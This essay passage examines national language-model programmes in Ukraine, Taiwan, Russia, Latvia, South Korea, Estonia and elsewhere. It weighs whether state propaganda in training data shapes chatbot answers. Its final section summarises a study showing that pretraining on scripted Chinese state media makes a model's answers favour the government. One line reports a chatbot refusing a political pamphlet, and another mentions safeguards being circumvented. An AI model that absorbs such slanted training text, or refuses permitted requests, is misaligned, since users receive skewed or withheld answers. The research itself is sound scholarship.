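Russia wants other countries to adopt its approach. The Atlantic Council points out that one of the law's aims is to promote Russian AI abroad, and that it lets state-supported developers export. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy head of Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind the GigaChat model, told Reuters in June 2026 that the bank was looking to Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania for customers. These would be governments that want their own AI but cannot afford to build it. Vedyakhin admitted that the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but said they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

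Some buyers presumably want a national model so that they can decide what it says about them. The Atlantic Council gives the example of a government that has its model suppress opposition content or label protests as security threats. A Western company might refuse to supply such a model, or its staff might leak the arrangement.

The buyer's sovereignty depends on terms that the law leaves open. A government that receives a copy of the model and runs it on its own machines can change the answers itself, while one that rents a service hosted in Russia depends on a Russian company for updates and filters, and its data is subject to laws that give Russian security agencies wide access. Russia is also in a weak position to sell independence, since Sberbank said in May that it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat.

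*The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) treats the spread of the concept itself as a form of influence. It links this spread to reflexive control, a Soviet theory of steering opponents' decisions by shaping their picture of the world. On this view, a democracy that takes up "AI sovereignty" may be helping to make an authoritarian idea respectable. That doesn't make Ukraine's worries about Russian propaganda less justified, and people can adopt the same term for different reasons, but it is a reason to look closely at what the democratic and authoritarian versions share.

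### How far the two arguments match

The case for a national model rests on four claims. The last is that enough people would use the model, which Russia can ensure by reserving some uses for approved models. Russia's first two claims take the same form as Ukraine's. The first is that foreign influence changes what widely used models say. Kyslyi attributes this to the amount of Russian text online, Chang to the share of Chinese text that comes from China, and Putin to foreign values in the training. Putin's premise has some basis. Western companies train their models largely on English text, so a Russian who finds that ChatGPT describes the world much as Western newspapers do is probably right.

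However, Ukraine's complaint is easier to test. An auditor can count how often a model repeats the story that Ukrainians staged the Bucha massacre. No audit could establish that a model had stopped suggesting alien values, so Putin's version of the argument would never require the state to stop intervening.

The second claim is that a domestic model would resist foreign influence. Russia's version of this claim also shares a weakness with Ukraine's, because a Russian "national" model may be built on a foreign one, as Ukraine's Siaivo is built on Google's Gemma.

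The arguments sound alike even on the third claim, that the model wouldn't simply replace the adversary's line with the government's. Nester in Ukraine and Ashmanov in Russia both object to chatbots that offer children two versions of events, and both want one answer. But Ashmanov was talking about Bucha, where United Nations investigators documented the killings, and Russian law protects the false answer.

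Every government thinks the evidence supports its own answer, so it matters most whether someone outside the government can show that the model is wrong and get it corrected.

Journalists in Russia can hardly report on the faults of Russian models. Since March 2022, spreading "false information" about the army has carried a sentence of up to 15 years. A journalist who reports that a Russian chatbot gets Bucha wrong has to say what happened there, which is a crime under that law. In 2023 Russia banned TV Rain, which found the draft rules, as an "undesirable organisation". By contrast, Економічна правда reports from Kyiv on Siaivo's missed deadlines, and AmCham Taiwan could publish doubts about TAIDE without trouble.

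Taiwanese publishers and citizens can sue government agencies and sometimes win, while Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. Taiwanese voters have also repeatedly removed the ruling party from office.

Researchers abroad often test Russian and Chinese models, and several Chinese models are open-weight, which makes them easier to examine than ChatGPT. Outside testing therefore distinguishes these models from others less than one might expect. But the testers lack leverage over the developers. A Russian developer who corrected an answer on Bucha after a critical study could fail the state's check and lose the benefits of passing.

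Ukraine gets some credit here because of the kind of country it is, rather than because of its model, Siaivo, which outsiders can't test because it isn't public. The war has also narrowed the Ukrainian media. In 2022 the main television channels merged their news into one state-backed broadcast. Taiwan has a stronger case because it can point to ordinary peacetime institutions.

### Every government chooses its sources

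A Russian official could call all of this hypocrisy. Ukraine and Taiwan also gather training text from state bodies. The Latvian developers of TildeOpen filtered out Russian-language text that they thought one-sided, which is a value judgement made before training instead of after it. Unelected American companies make such choices too.

Much of this is correct. There is no neutral way to choose what a model reads. Siaivo's expert committee also assesses the model's answers, so one cannot say that democracies only choose texts while authoritarian states police answers.

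I think the reply fails because Russia and China restrict other models and Ukraine doesn't. A service that fails China's assessment can't legally be offered to the Chinese public. A Russian model that fails loses data and copyright protection, and from next March it may be barred from whole sectors of the economy. Lapa and MamayLM need no approval from Siaivo's committee, and a Ukrainian who distrusts Siaivo can open ChatGPT and compare. A government's choice of sources does far less harm when people can easily find a model built on different ones. If Ukraine or Taiwan made its national model compulsory in schools, or gave legal privileges only to models whose answers a ministry had approved, it would move much closer to Russia's position, however good its archives were.

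The other difference is whether outsiders can see the choice. Ukraine plans to publish the datasets made for Siaivo, and Taiwan's corpus is already online, so critics can point out what is missing. Russia's draft also allows some scrutiny, since it provides for publishing the test questions. Unless Ukraine publishes its committee's questions too, Russians will know more about how their government examines a model's answers than Ukrainians will about theirs.

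## National models built mainly for other reasons

Ukraine, Taiwan and Russia all justify their models partly by the answers their citizens get from foreign ones. Most other governments that pay for a language model give different reasons. Tanner and colleagues compared national approaches to AI sovereignty and found that the case for it rests mainly on four aims: keeping critical systems secure and running, capturing economic value, fitting AI to local language and law, and gaining influence over international rules. They mention "malign influence" under security, alongside disruption and surveillance.

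The table compares ten programmes. The costs for Taiwan, Singapore, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) come from Chavez, who collected them in November 2024. They are only roughly comparable, since some cover a whole programme and others a single model.

| Country and model | How developers built it | Funder and cost | Main stated reasons | Hostile states' claims among the reasons? | Latest status |
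|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Siaivo | Continued pretraining of Google's Gemma | Kyivstar, a private company; estimates run from $1 million to $8 million | Answers from Ukrainian sources, data kept at home, lower running costs | Yes, among the leading ones | Closed tests; public access planned for January 2027 |
| Taiwan, TAIDE | Further training of Meta's Llama | Government; $7.4 million | Countering Chinese chatbots, fit with Taiwanese culture | Yes, among the leading ones | In development in January 2026, with some firms and universities using it |
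| Latvia, TildeOpen | From scratch | Tilde, a private company, on a public European supercomputer | Quality in 34 European languages | Yes, a secondary one | Released with open weights |
| Switzerland, Apertus | From scratch | Federal technology institutes and the national supercomputing centre | Openness, compliance with copyright and privacy law, many languages | No | Released September 2025 |
| Singapore, SEA-LION | First version from scratch, later ones from Llama and Gemma | Government; $52 million | Southeast Asian languages and cultures, a regional role in AI | No, though its developers object to American bias | Released; Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on it |
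| South Korea, national foundation model | From scratch, by competing teams | Government; about 200 billion won ($150 million) at the start | Less dependence on foreign models, industry, public services | No | Three teams left; two finalists due in February 2027 |
| India, IndiaAI models | From scratch, by chosen start-ups | Government, mainly through subsidised computing | Indian languages, domestic industry | No | First large models presented in February 2026 |
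| Japan, Fugaku-LLM | From scratch | Public supercomputer; cost undisclosed | Independence from foreign technology | No | Released by 2024 |
| Netherlands, GPT-NL | From scratch | Government; about $15 million | A Dutch model under Dutch control | No | Unreleased in November 2024 |
| UAE, Falcon | From scratch, mostly on English text | Government; undisclosed | Economic standing, partnerships abroad | No | Several versions released |

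### How often hostile states come up

Fear of a hostile state's claims is a leading reason for two of the ten programmes, a secondary reason for one, and not a stated reason for the other seven. The three programmes are from Ukraine, Taiwan and Latvia, each of which lies beside a larger power that once ruled it or claims it now. That power publishes heavily in a language many Ukrainians, Taiwanese or Latvians read. The concern is mildest in Latvia, where Tilde's engineers cite research on Russian propaganda only to explain one step in cleaning their data.

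In the AI action plan it published in February 2026, the South Korean government justifies a domestic general-purpose model by the risks that dependence on particular countries or companies poses to security, the economy and control over data. The plan does not mention foreign accounts of events, even though South Korea has a hostile neighbour that speaks its language. This is most likely because North Korea puts very little text on the open web, so almost all the Korean text that models learn from comes from the South. South Korean officials do worry about false information, but the plan leaves that problem to the intelligence service, which is to improve its tools for detecting deepfakes.

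Officials may have reasons they don't publish. Chavez notes that very few governments building models mention defence or intelligence aims in public, although such aims probably exist. A small country that trades with both China and the United States also has good reason not to say whose propaganda worries it. The count therefore shows how governments publicly justify the spending, and it may understate how many share Ukraine's concern.

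The reasons governments gave for building national models show little sign that concern about foreign influence spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and many people outside China began using a Chinese chatbot. Ukraine announced its model two months later, but its officials talk about Russia. South Korea began its project that June and gave other reasons. India called for proposals within days of DeepSeek's success, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, treated DeepSeek mainly as proof that a country could build a capable model with a modest number of chips. Taiwan had already worried about Chinese chatbots since 2023. This is a small sample, but it suggests that DeepSeek encouraged governments mostly by making a model look affordable.

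### Quality in the language

The most common reason for building a national model is that existing models write the national language badly. *TildeOpen LLM* cites a finding that Llama 3, when writing freely in Baltic and Slavic languages, makes a mistake in about one word in six. It also points out that even for EuroLLM, a model made for Europe, about half the training text is in English and only 9% is in all of Europe's smaller languages combined.

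Tilde could not find much more Latvian or Estonian text, so it repeated text in scarce languages up to 2.5 times. For the first 7.5% of training and the last 25%, it trained the model on roughly equal amounts of each language. In between, it used the languages in closer to their natural proportions, so that the model could still learn from the much larger stock of English, German and French text.

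In human evaluations, TildeOpen made up to ten times fewer errors per hundred words than Gemma 2, a Google model of similar size. It also did better on reading comprehension (84.7% against 79.5%), but on a translated test of general knowledge it scored 59.9% to Gemma 2's 69.3%. A model with excellent Latvian but patchier knowledge is a good choice for drafting letters, but a more doubtful one for giving citizens better answers about subjects such as history.

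Concerns about language overlap with concerns about values. Chavez reports that SEA-LION's developers complained of a "West Coast American bias" in American models. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a 2026 commentary by the economist David Lam, argues that countries want control over models because the choice of data and training determines the answers their citizens receive. This resembles Ukraine's argument, but it doesn't depend on an enemy running an operation against the country. Singapore's developers only need to show that a model trained mostly on English misreads how people in Jakarta or Bangkok talk.

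### Confidential data

Under South Korea's action plan, the science ministry is to build a "K-cybersecurity" language model to analyse attacks on Korean networks. The model has to learn from reports of real intrusions, which reveal where Korean systems are weak, and the officials who wrote the plan do not want that information to leave the country. They also want to end their dependence on the general-purpose models of global technology companies.

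In the proposed cycle, detection systems in government agencies look for unusual activity, engineers clean the data on new kinds of attack, and the model trains on that data so that it recognises the next attack sooner.

This argument is hard to dispute, but it mainly supports running a model at home. A foreign open-weight model on the ministry's own computers would keep the attack reports just as secret. Building a model from scratch adds protection only against something a foreign maker put in during training, such as a hidden weakness, which a security agency may reasonably care about more than a school does.

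### The risk of being cut off

This risk was mostly hypothetical until 2026. On 13 June, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to the newest models from the American company Anthropic, which had released them that Tuesday, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that two weeks later the government let Anthropic supply one of the models, Mythos, to some "trusted" American firms.

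In Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*, a South Korean science ministry official said that some people had doubted the need for a Korean model while good foreign ones were available, and that the export controls had made the mood toward one more positive. Lee Jinwon, technology chief of the Korean chip company HyperAccel, expected access to return soon but feared that Washington could restrict it again at any time.

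It is unclear whether a Korean model could stand in for Mythos. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the project's original target, set in June 2025, was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In the August 2026 evaluation, the four remaining teams averaged 22.5 points out of 40 on the benchmarks, and none passed 30, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. The government kept three teams and promised them six months of computing worth about 120 billion won.

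South Korea has since decided that its existing national model project is not enough. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the country will spend 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) on a separate programme for frontier models, starting in March 2027. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says the existing project will continue because industry also needs cheaper, specialised models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that companies and agencies would choose the national model once a better Korean one existed.

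A country that only wants to keep its services running if it loses access to foreign models can download an open-weight model, which is cheaper than building its own, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy. But that copy will become outdated, and the developer may stop releasing new versions. Lam makes this point in favour of Malaysia's ILMU, which the conglomerate YTL built from scratch and which would remain available if the terms of foreign models changed.

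### Industrial policy

Spain has invested the most in language as a business. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports that in 2022 the Spanish government allocated €1 billion over five years to a plan for Spanish and the country's other languages, after a €90 million project that began in 2015. Slovakia, by comparison, has spent about €30,000 a year on its national text collection. Spain hopes to dominate AI services in Latin America, where several hundred million potential customers speak Spanish. Kayser-Bril suspects that Spain's work on Basque, Galician, Valencian and Catalan may also be meant to outdo regional governments that lean towards independence.

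South Korea combines the same motive with its security case. When the ministry chose five teams in August 2025, it praised them for pursuing "the essence of sovereign AI" by building from scratch, and for letting other companies use their models commercially, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The published scoring a year later gave 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert judgement and 25 to users' ratings. It had no separate category for how a model handles disputed facts, and teams competing for state money will naturally work on what earns points.

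The usual objection to industrial policy, that governments are not good at choosing winners, applies here. The teams the evaluators dropped included Naver, one of Korea's largest internet companies. An industry official complained to Nam that losing could make a company look technically weak.

### Copyright and openness

Switzerland's Apertus, Latin for "open", is the best example of a model that its builders justify by how they made it. The federal technology institutes in Zurich and Lausanne released it with its training data, code and parameters. They excluded pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if others had collected the text before the owners opted out. A Swiss bank or ministry can therefore use the model with less fear of a lawsuit, and a researcher can check what its training data included about Crimea.

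A developer that respects opt-outs could end up with a larger share of propaganda in its training data than one that ignores them, unless it also filters the propaganda out. Newspapers that depend on subscriptions have a reason to refuse crawlers, while propaganda networks want crawlers to copy everything.

South Korea's officials want to solve the copyright problem by law. Under the action plan, the science ministry must draft a bill by the end of 2026 that would let developers train on protected works when they build models in the public interest. The plan gives the national foundation model as an example. Russia offers its approved models a similar privilege but, unlike the Korean plan, attaches a condition about what they must answer.

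### Bargaining power

Some governments hope that owning a model will earn them a say in how the world regulates AI. Chavez argues that a country with its own model can show expertise and a direct stake, even if it is outside the small group that has led negotiations so far. The UAE's Falcon fits this aim better than any cultural one. Its developers trained it mainly on English sources, using Amazon's cloud, and gave it away. The government then launched a $300 million foundation to support partnerships around open models and help others adapt Falcon.

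It isn't clear how much influence this gives. Lam's own example of dependence suggests another source of power. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began letting users make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned it within weeks and lifted the bans only after xAI restricted the feature. They didn't need a model to rival Grok, because xAI wanted to keep its users there.

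### What the other reasons change

A government already paying for a model for one of these reasons has to justify only the extra cost of making it resist false claims. At Tilde that cost seems to have been small. Its developers blocked disinformation sites using existing lists, including one from Latvia's media regulator. They also sorted the Russian text into 200 groups by vocabulary and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Latvian even after the repetition.

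The filter is crude because it goes by subject, so it presumably removed work by Russian journalists who oppose the war as well as by those who support it. The five benchmarks Tilde reports test grammar, reading, knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether the filter worked, though Latvia lost little if it didn't.

A project justified only by foreign influence has no other benefits to help justify its cost. Suppose protection would be worth $20 million to a country if all four claims behind the argument held. At an 80% chance for each, the expected value is about $8 million. That would easily cover a filter and several rounds of tests on an existing model, but not a programme on the scale of SEA-LION's $52 million. Siaivo, at $1–8 million, might just be worth the cost, which is one reason Ukraine's choice to adapt Gemma makes more sense than its critics may allow.

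Building a national model for other reasons also makes it more likely that people will use it. An agency that adopts a domestic model to keep its files in the country will use it regardless of its views on propaganda, and everyone who deals with the agency benefits. But these other reasons don't make the model less likely to repeat the government's own line. A ministry that pays for a model to help farmers or translate letters is just as tempted to make it give a flattering account of the country's history as one worried about foreign influence.

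Building a model for a national language does not automatically protect it from foreign influence. In 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a test version of a model meant to handle traditional Chinese text better. Chavez reports that when someone asked it "What is National Day?", it gave the People's Republic's date, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. The developers blamed unexpected uses and the model's tendency to invent things, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made such mistakes worse.

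Several weak reasons for building a national model do not add up to a strong one when each has its own cheaper alternative. Secrecy may need only a domestic server, and guarding against a cut-off may need only a saved copy of an open model. If a government would not have built the model for those purposes, it cannot treat the building cost as already paid and count protection from propaganda as a bonus.

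## The case for repairing widely used models instead

Estonia borders Russia, as Latvia does, and its language has only 1.3 million speakers, but its government isn't trying to replace ChatGPT. *Small Languages, Big Models* (Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik, 2026) reports that Estonian officials thought they could not build a competitive alternative to the global models and decided to help those models learn Estonian instead. In early 2025 they opened the national corpus, almost four billion words of Estonian text, to AI developers, and Meta was among the first to show interest. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, argued that Estonian would survive only if AI could use the language and understand the culture (ERR News, *Estonia gives Meta access to 4 billion words*).

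Arvi Tavast, director of the Estonian Language Institute (EKI), gave the financial argument in ERR News' *EKI*. Meta's AI budget for 2025 was $60 billion, almost three times Estonia's state budget. Because Meta lets others use its models, Tavast expected Estonia to get the improved model back, which a company with closed models would not offer.

Pakosta and Tavast were mainly concerned with good Estonian, but developers could also repair their models to resist propaganda. Scroll.media's *27 AI Models Tested on Ukraine* reports that the team behind the test recommended monitoring models' answers and re-annotating the training data. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Esade Business School, quoted by the Associated Press in Tang (2026), *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, suggests that developers stop treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as independent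 voices. That would reduce the influence of the Pravda network, which mostly republishes other outlets' material, if developers can recognise translations as copies. It would not affect hotels listed in "Simferopol, Russian Federation", because each listing is a separate text.

Four objections to national models support repairing widely used ones instead. They come from people with quite different worries, and each could weaken a different part of the argument for building models at home.

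### Missing sources

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubt that Russia has manipulated chatbots to any great extent. They asked four chatbots about claims spread by the Pravda network, and few of the answers repeated a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost only when asked about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers reason that if Russia had successfully manipulated the models, such citations would appear across all kinds of questions. They conclude that the likelier cause is data voids, or poorly covered subjects. To get a false answer, a user has to ask something very specific about such a subject, and the chatbot's safeguards also have to fail.

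They also think that exaggerating the danger does harm. Kremlin campaigns inflate their influence, partly to justify their budgets, and alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable media and raise support for repressive policies. Their remedies don't include building a model, but they do include warnings when a search hits a data void, support for journalism that fills the gaps, and more access for auditors. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), another sceptic reports trying two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers, though the writer admits that the test was anecdotal.

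Supporters of national models can reply that propaganda operations often exploit data voids. *Talking points*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting these voids. An article in Lawfare, an American national security publication, describes how a false story saturates fringe outlets and AI systems then reinforce it by summarising those outlets.

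Alyukov and colleagues concede that data voids may be created artificially and that a campaign could target them. They doubt that Pravda does this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes in bulk will fill many voids without targeting them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a supposed biological laboratory in Armenia gets the same bad source whether or not the network meant to fill that void.

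This objection challenges the claim that hostile states change what widely used models say by enough to matter. It weakens Tsvok's claim of "poisoning" much more than Nester and Kyslyi's complaint that the web holds too little Ukrainian text. The sceptics and the Ukrainians nearly agree on that complaint, since both want more reliable material. They differ over whether to put it on the open web, where every developer can use it, or into a national model.

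The study also leaves part of the problem unexamined, because its questions were in English. According to the news site Domino Theory, Yuh-Jye Lee initiated TAIDE after noticing that ChatGPT gave very "Chinese" answers to questions in Mandarin. By their own reasoning, Alyukov and colleagues would have to concede the argument if chatbots cited Pravda about as often on well-covered subjects as on obscure ones. Repeating their test in Ukrainian and Russian would be a good way to check.

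### The same web and the same base models

Even if the influence is real, a national model built on a foreign one may inherit it, as Siaivo may from Gemma. *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race* (Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how such projects also come to depend on American companies that sell "sovereignty as a service". Nvidia, for instance, supplies a country with chips, trains its engineers to use Nvidia's own models, and may gain local language data in the process. The paper compares this to the schemes through which European companies built railways and ports in the colonies.

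Some national models are built on a foreign company's model, which weakens the claim that they would resist an adversary's influence. Domino Theory reports that the developers of Taiwan's TAIDE took Meta's Llama 2 and 3, which had not been trained on Taiwanese data, and tuned them to give such data priority. They stopped at seven or eight billion parameters because they lacked enough text that they could legally use. In *Improving Estonian Language Capabilities in Open LLMs*, Sirts describes an Estonian prototype that continues the pretraining of a small Llama model, and suggests a training mix of only a quarter Estonian text, with the rest in English, mathematics and code.

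An advocate of repair would argue that a country should give its texts to Meta rather than add them to a copy of Llama, so that everyone who uses Llama benefits.

Artūrs Vasiļevskis, the head of Tilde, told the European supercomputing centre LUMI that TildeOpen shows Europe can make its own foundation models. He offers it to governments as a base for national models. A government that distrusts the text used to train Gemma or Llama could start from TildeOpen instead, if it accepted the model's weaker general knowledge.

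Builders who keep the foreign base can cite one of the lessons Sirts lists, that a smaller amount of varied, high-quality text helps more than a large amount of similar text. People who know the language are better placed to choose that text than engineers in California. This supports local expertise, but the experts could just as well give their selection to Meta.

Yew and colleagues accept that open-source models can be extremely worthwhile, and object mainly to what companies and governments say about them. The fairest test would ask a national model and the unmodified model it started from the same contested questions, in every language that citizens use. If the national model repeated far fewer of the adversary's claims, the shared base would no longer be a strong objection.

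### Independence by degrees

Since full independence is out of reach for almost every country, Tanner and colleagues treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. They want governments to ask the same questions about each layer of AI. Would a disruption there stall everything else? Could the government improve its position within about three to five years? Are there other suppliers? If the country must depend on foreigners, could contracts, a wider choice of suppliers or better technical design reduce the risk? They call the resulting policy "managed interdependence". They advise countries with enough resources to invest in frontier models, and the rest to adapt open-weight models and build the capacity to evaluate models independently.

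They warn that governments which aim for more may pay for things that already exist or that few people will use, and that "sovereign AI" can be a cover for protectionism. They distinguish protectionism from ordinary industrial strategy by asking whether a policy mainly builds capacity at home while leaving the market open, or discriminates against foreign suppliers in favour of national champions. By that test, Russia's power to reserve sectors for approved models is protectionist, while Ukraine's Siaivo so far is not.

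Much of this does not weaken the case for Siaivo, because adapting Gemma is close to what Tanner and colleagues recommend. But their objection does count against the claim that no cheaper remedy would work as well. They argue that American companies are already good at adapting models to other languages, and Microsoft is extending its own to European languages with little digitised text.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that most countries need to adapt the best available AI rather than build a model from scratch. The company is testing a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows local curricula. It allows its consumer products to change their language or tone for a country, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented", and ChatGPT must tell users when the law has required it to leave something out.

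The strongest objection to repair is that companies have little commercial reason to correct errors in a small language. Estonia's experience, the supposed model for repair, supports this. Tavast told ERR News that his institute and the ministry had spent years trying to convince Meta to accept the corpus for free. The ministry announced that Meta would get access, then changed the title of its press release to say only that Meta was "interested" and told a newspaper that there was no separate deal. Tavast also thinks the major developers have probably already processed far more Estonian than the corpus contains, in which case the gift may not change much.

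A company that does make corrections can later stop making them. In dev.ua, the Ukrainian IT specialist Tim Roman cited Elon Musk's Starlink satellites as a case of a foreign supplier putting pressure on Ukraine. In *AI's biggest risk is becoming a geopolitical dependency*, Haefner (2026) complains that too many executives choose AI models without asking who ultimately controls them.

Many supporters of national models don't want full independence either. Gordon's *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (2026) describes the aim as not being "tethered to anybody else". So the two sides differ mostly over how much a country should pay for an alternative. Estonia pays for several alternatives at once. Uiboaed and Aedmaa's *Advancing Language Resources* lists Meta, the French company Mistral, the Estonian model project and TildeOpen among the institute's partners. Lithuania has put more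 into tools for particular tasks. In 2024 its economy ministry offered over €12 million for Lithuanian-language AI, including systems to detect disinformation, which Gołębiowska and Kuczyńska-Zonik say general-purpose models tend to do badly.

Tanner and colleagues accept that there are sound reasons to want control over AI, including language and national security, but they expect domestic systems to be costly and often worse than foreign ones. If agencies and citizens kept choosing a national model when they were free to use an adapted foreign one, that would be strong evidence against their argument. Neither side can currently say how quickly companies fix errors, so it would also help if Estonia published the errors it reports to Meta and OpenAI and the dates the companies fixed them.

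### Culture as a pretext

In Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, Kian Vesteinsson and Grant Baker of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, warn that some governments will use the promotion of local culture to justify censorship. One of their examples is Pathumma, a model that a Thai state agency released in 2025 and trained to "understand Thai context and culture". Thai authorities heavily censor criticism of the monarchy, and Vesteinsson and Baker expect developers who yield to official pressure to build the same limits into their models. The article reports no test of Pathumma's answers, so this is still a prediction.

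A model with more information about a country won't necessarily answer questions about it frankly. Vesteinsson and Baker cite an experiment by Gazzetta, a media research lab, which found that China's DeepSeek contained more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini but suppressed more of it.

Some Taiwanese share the concern, including Alice Yang, a researcher at the Institute for National Defense and Security Research. She told Domino Theory that she distrusts government-funded AI projects and that most governments, not only China's and Russia's, find digital sovereignty appealing. Kayser-Bril gives an older example of this appeal. In the mid-1930s Moscow required the Soviet Union's languages to use the Cyrillic alphabet because it regarded alphabets that didn't look Russian as seditious.

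These critics argue that a national model could replace the adversary's line with the home government's, but they don't reject national models outright. Vesteinsson and Baker call it sensible to develop AI that reflects local culture, and want governments to assess the effect on human rights, be open about how they build the systems, and consult civil society. Ju-Chun Ko, a Taiwanese opposition legislator who supports sovereign AI, proposes that civic groups such as g0v audit Taiwan's model. If such groups found that a national model criticised its own government as readily as others, the objection would be much weaker in that country. It is weakest in places like Estonia, which *Freedom on the Net 2026* (Vesteinsson, 2026) ranks as the freest online environment of 38 countries. Estonia has mostly chosen to repair widely used models anyway, because of cost.

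Supporters can add that widely used models also reflect censorship. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body, asked ten commercial models for political criticism. Tang reports that Anthropic's Claude agreed to make a pamphlet against Donald Trump or Britain's King Charles but declined to make one against Thailand's king. A Thai dissident who distrusted Pathumma would have got little help from Claude.

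Adapting a foreign model doesn't keep a government from influencing its answers either. On the day OpenAI published its rules on adaptation, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government that might restrict content. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI has promised not to change the balance of facts in products it offers directly to consumers, but that promise might not cover a version for a government's own use, even if OpenAI's general ban on using its models for manipulation still applied.

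## Does state media in training data change what models say?

Tests of chatbots that search the web, like the one Alyukov and colleagues ran, can't always show whether a false claim came from the search results or from the model's training. A government deciding whether to build its own model needs to know which, because an operator can block a bad site from search immediately, but every copy of a model keeps what it learned in training.

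The best evidence on what models learn comes from *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026). They argue that governments already influence widely used models just by controlling the press at home, because developers train on whatever text is easy to copy. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

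China suits this research because one form of its media control can be traced. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles, and the central government directs newspapers to print them. Members of the team had already identified 530,694 such articles in party and commercial papers. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved news. It calls the combined set "state-coordinated media".

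### How much of it developers collect

The team first looked for these articles in CulturaX, a public collection of cleaned web text drawn from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part holds 189 million documents. The researchers split each text into overlapping runs of five words, scored from 0 to 1 how many runs two texts shared, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. This threshold is low, but the menus and advertisements around an article on a web page can reduce the score even when the article was copied, and people who compared matched pairs generally suspected copying.

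They matched 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the overall rate, while those that named political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3.3% to 24%. The highest rate was for documents about the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website.

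Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other parts of the web, where people and organisations had copied or reused the official wording. Blocking every known government and news site would leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matched documents. Comparing texts with the original scripts would catch far more, but identifying those scripts took years of research. Filtering by subject, as Tilde did with Russian text, doesn't require the scripts, but it also removes honest writing.

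Counts based on web addresses therefore probably understate the influence of state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* identifies state media by address and finds that they supply 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, another large training collection. That is about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by comparing texts, though the comparison is rough because the collections differ.

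OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so a public collection doesn't show what they trained on. To test whether commercial models had trained on state-coordinated text, the team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that are typical of such text and rare elsewhere, and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models supplied the rest for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

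The models are unlikely to have guessed the official slogans, because the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the other set of phrases. The test is good evidence that the companies' models were trained on Chinese state text, but it doesn't show that this training changed their answers.

### What the text does to a model

To test that, the team continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight Meta model whose original training data included little Chinese. They trained one kind of model on scripted articles and another on state-controlled news that covered the same topics and dates but that the government had not scripted. They trained a third kind on random Chinese web pages, excluding any documents from the other two sets. All the models then went through the same standard post-training in English.

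The researchers asked each model and the original Llama 2 the same 144 questions about China, and scored which answer was more favourable to the Chinese government. A score of 50% would mean the extra training had made no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect.

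Asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model said yes, as did a model trained on 64,000 random web pages. A model trained on 64,000 unscripted news articles denied it and described a hybrid system. A model trained on the same number of scripted articles called China a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy". The researchers chose this example to illustrate the differences. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much.

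The experiment is also much simpler than commercial training. The 6,400 articles came last in the model's training before post-training, and the rest of its training data included little Chinese text to offset them. In commercial training, the same articles would be scattered among billions of pages, many of them critical of China. Waight and colleagues say they can't know how closely they imitated the real process. But they repeated the full experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one old model produced the result.

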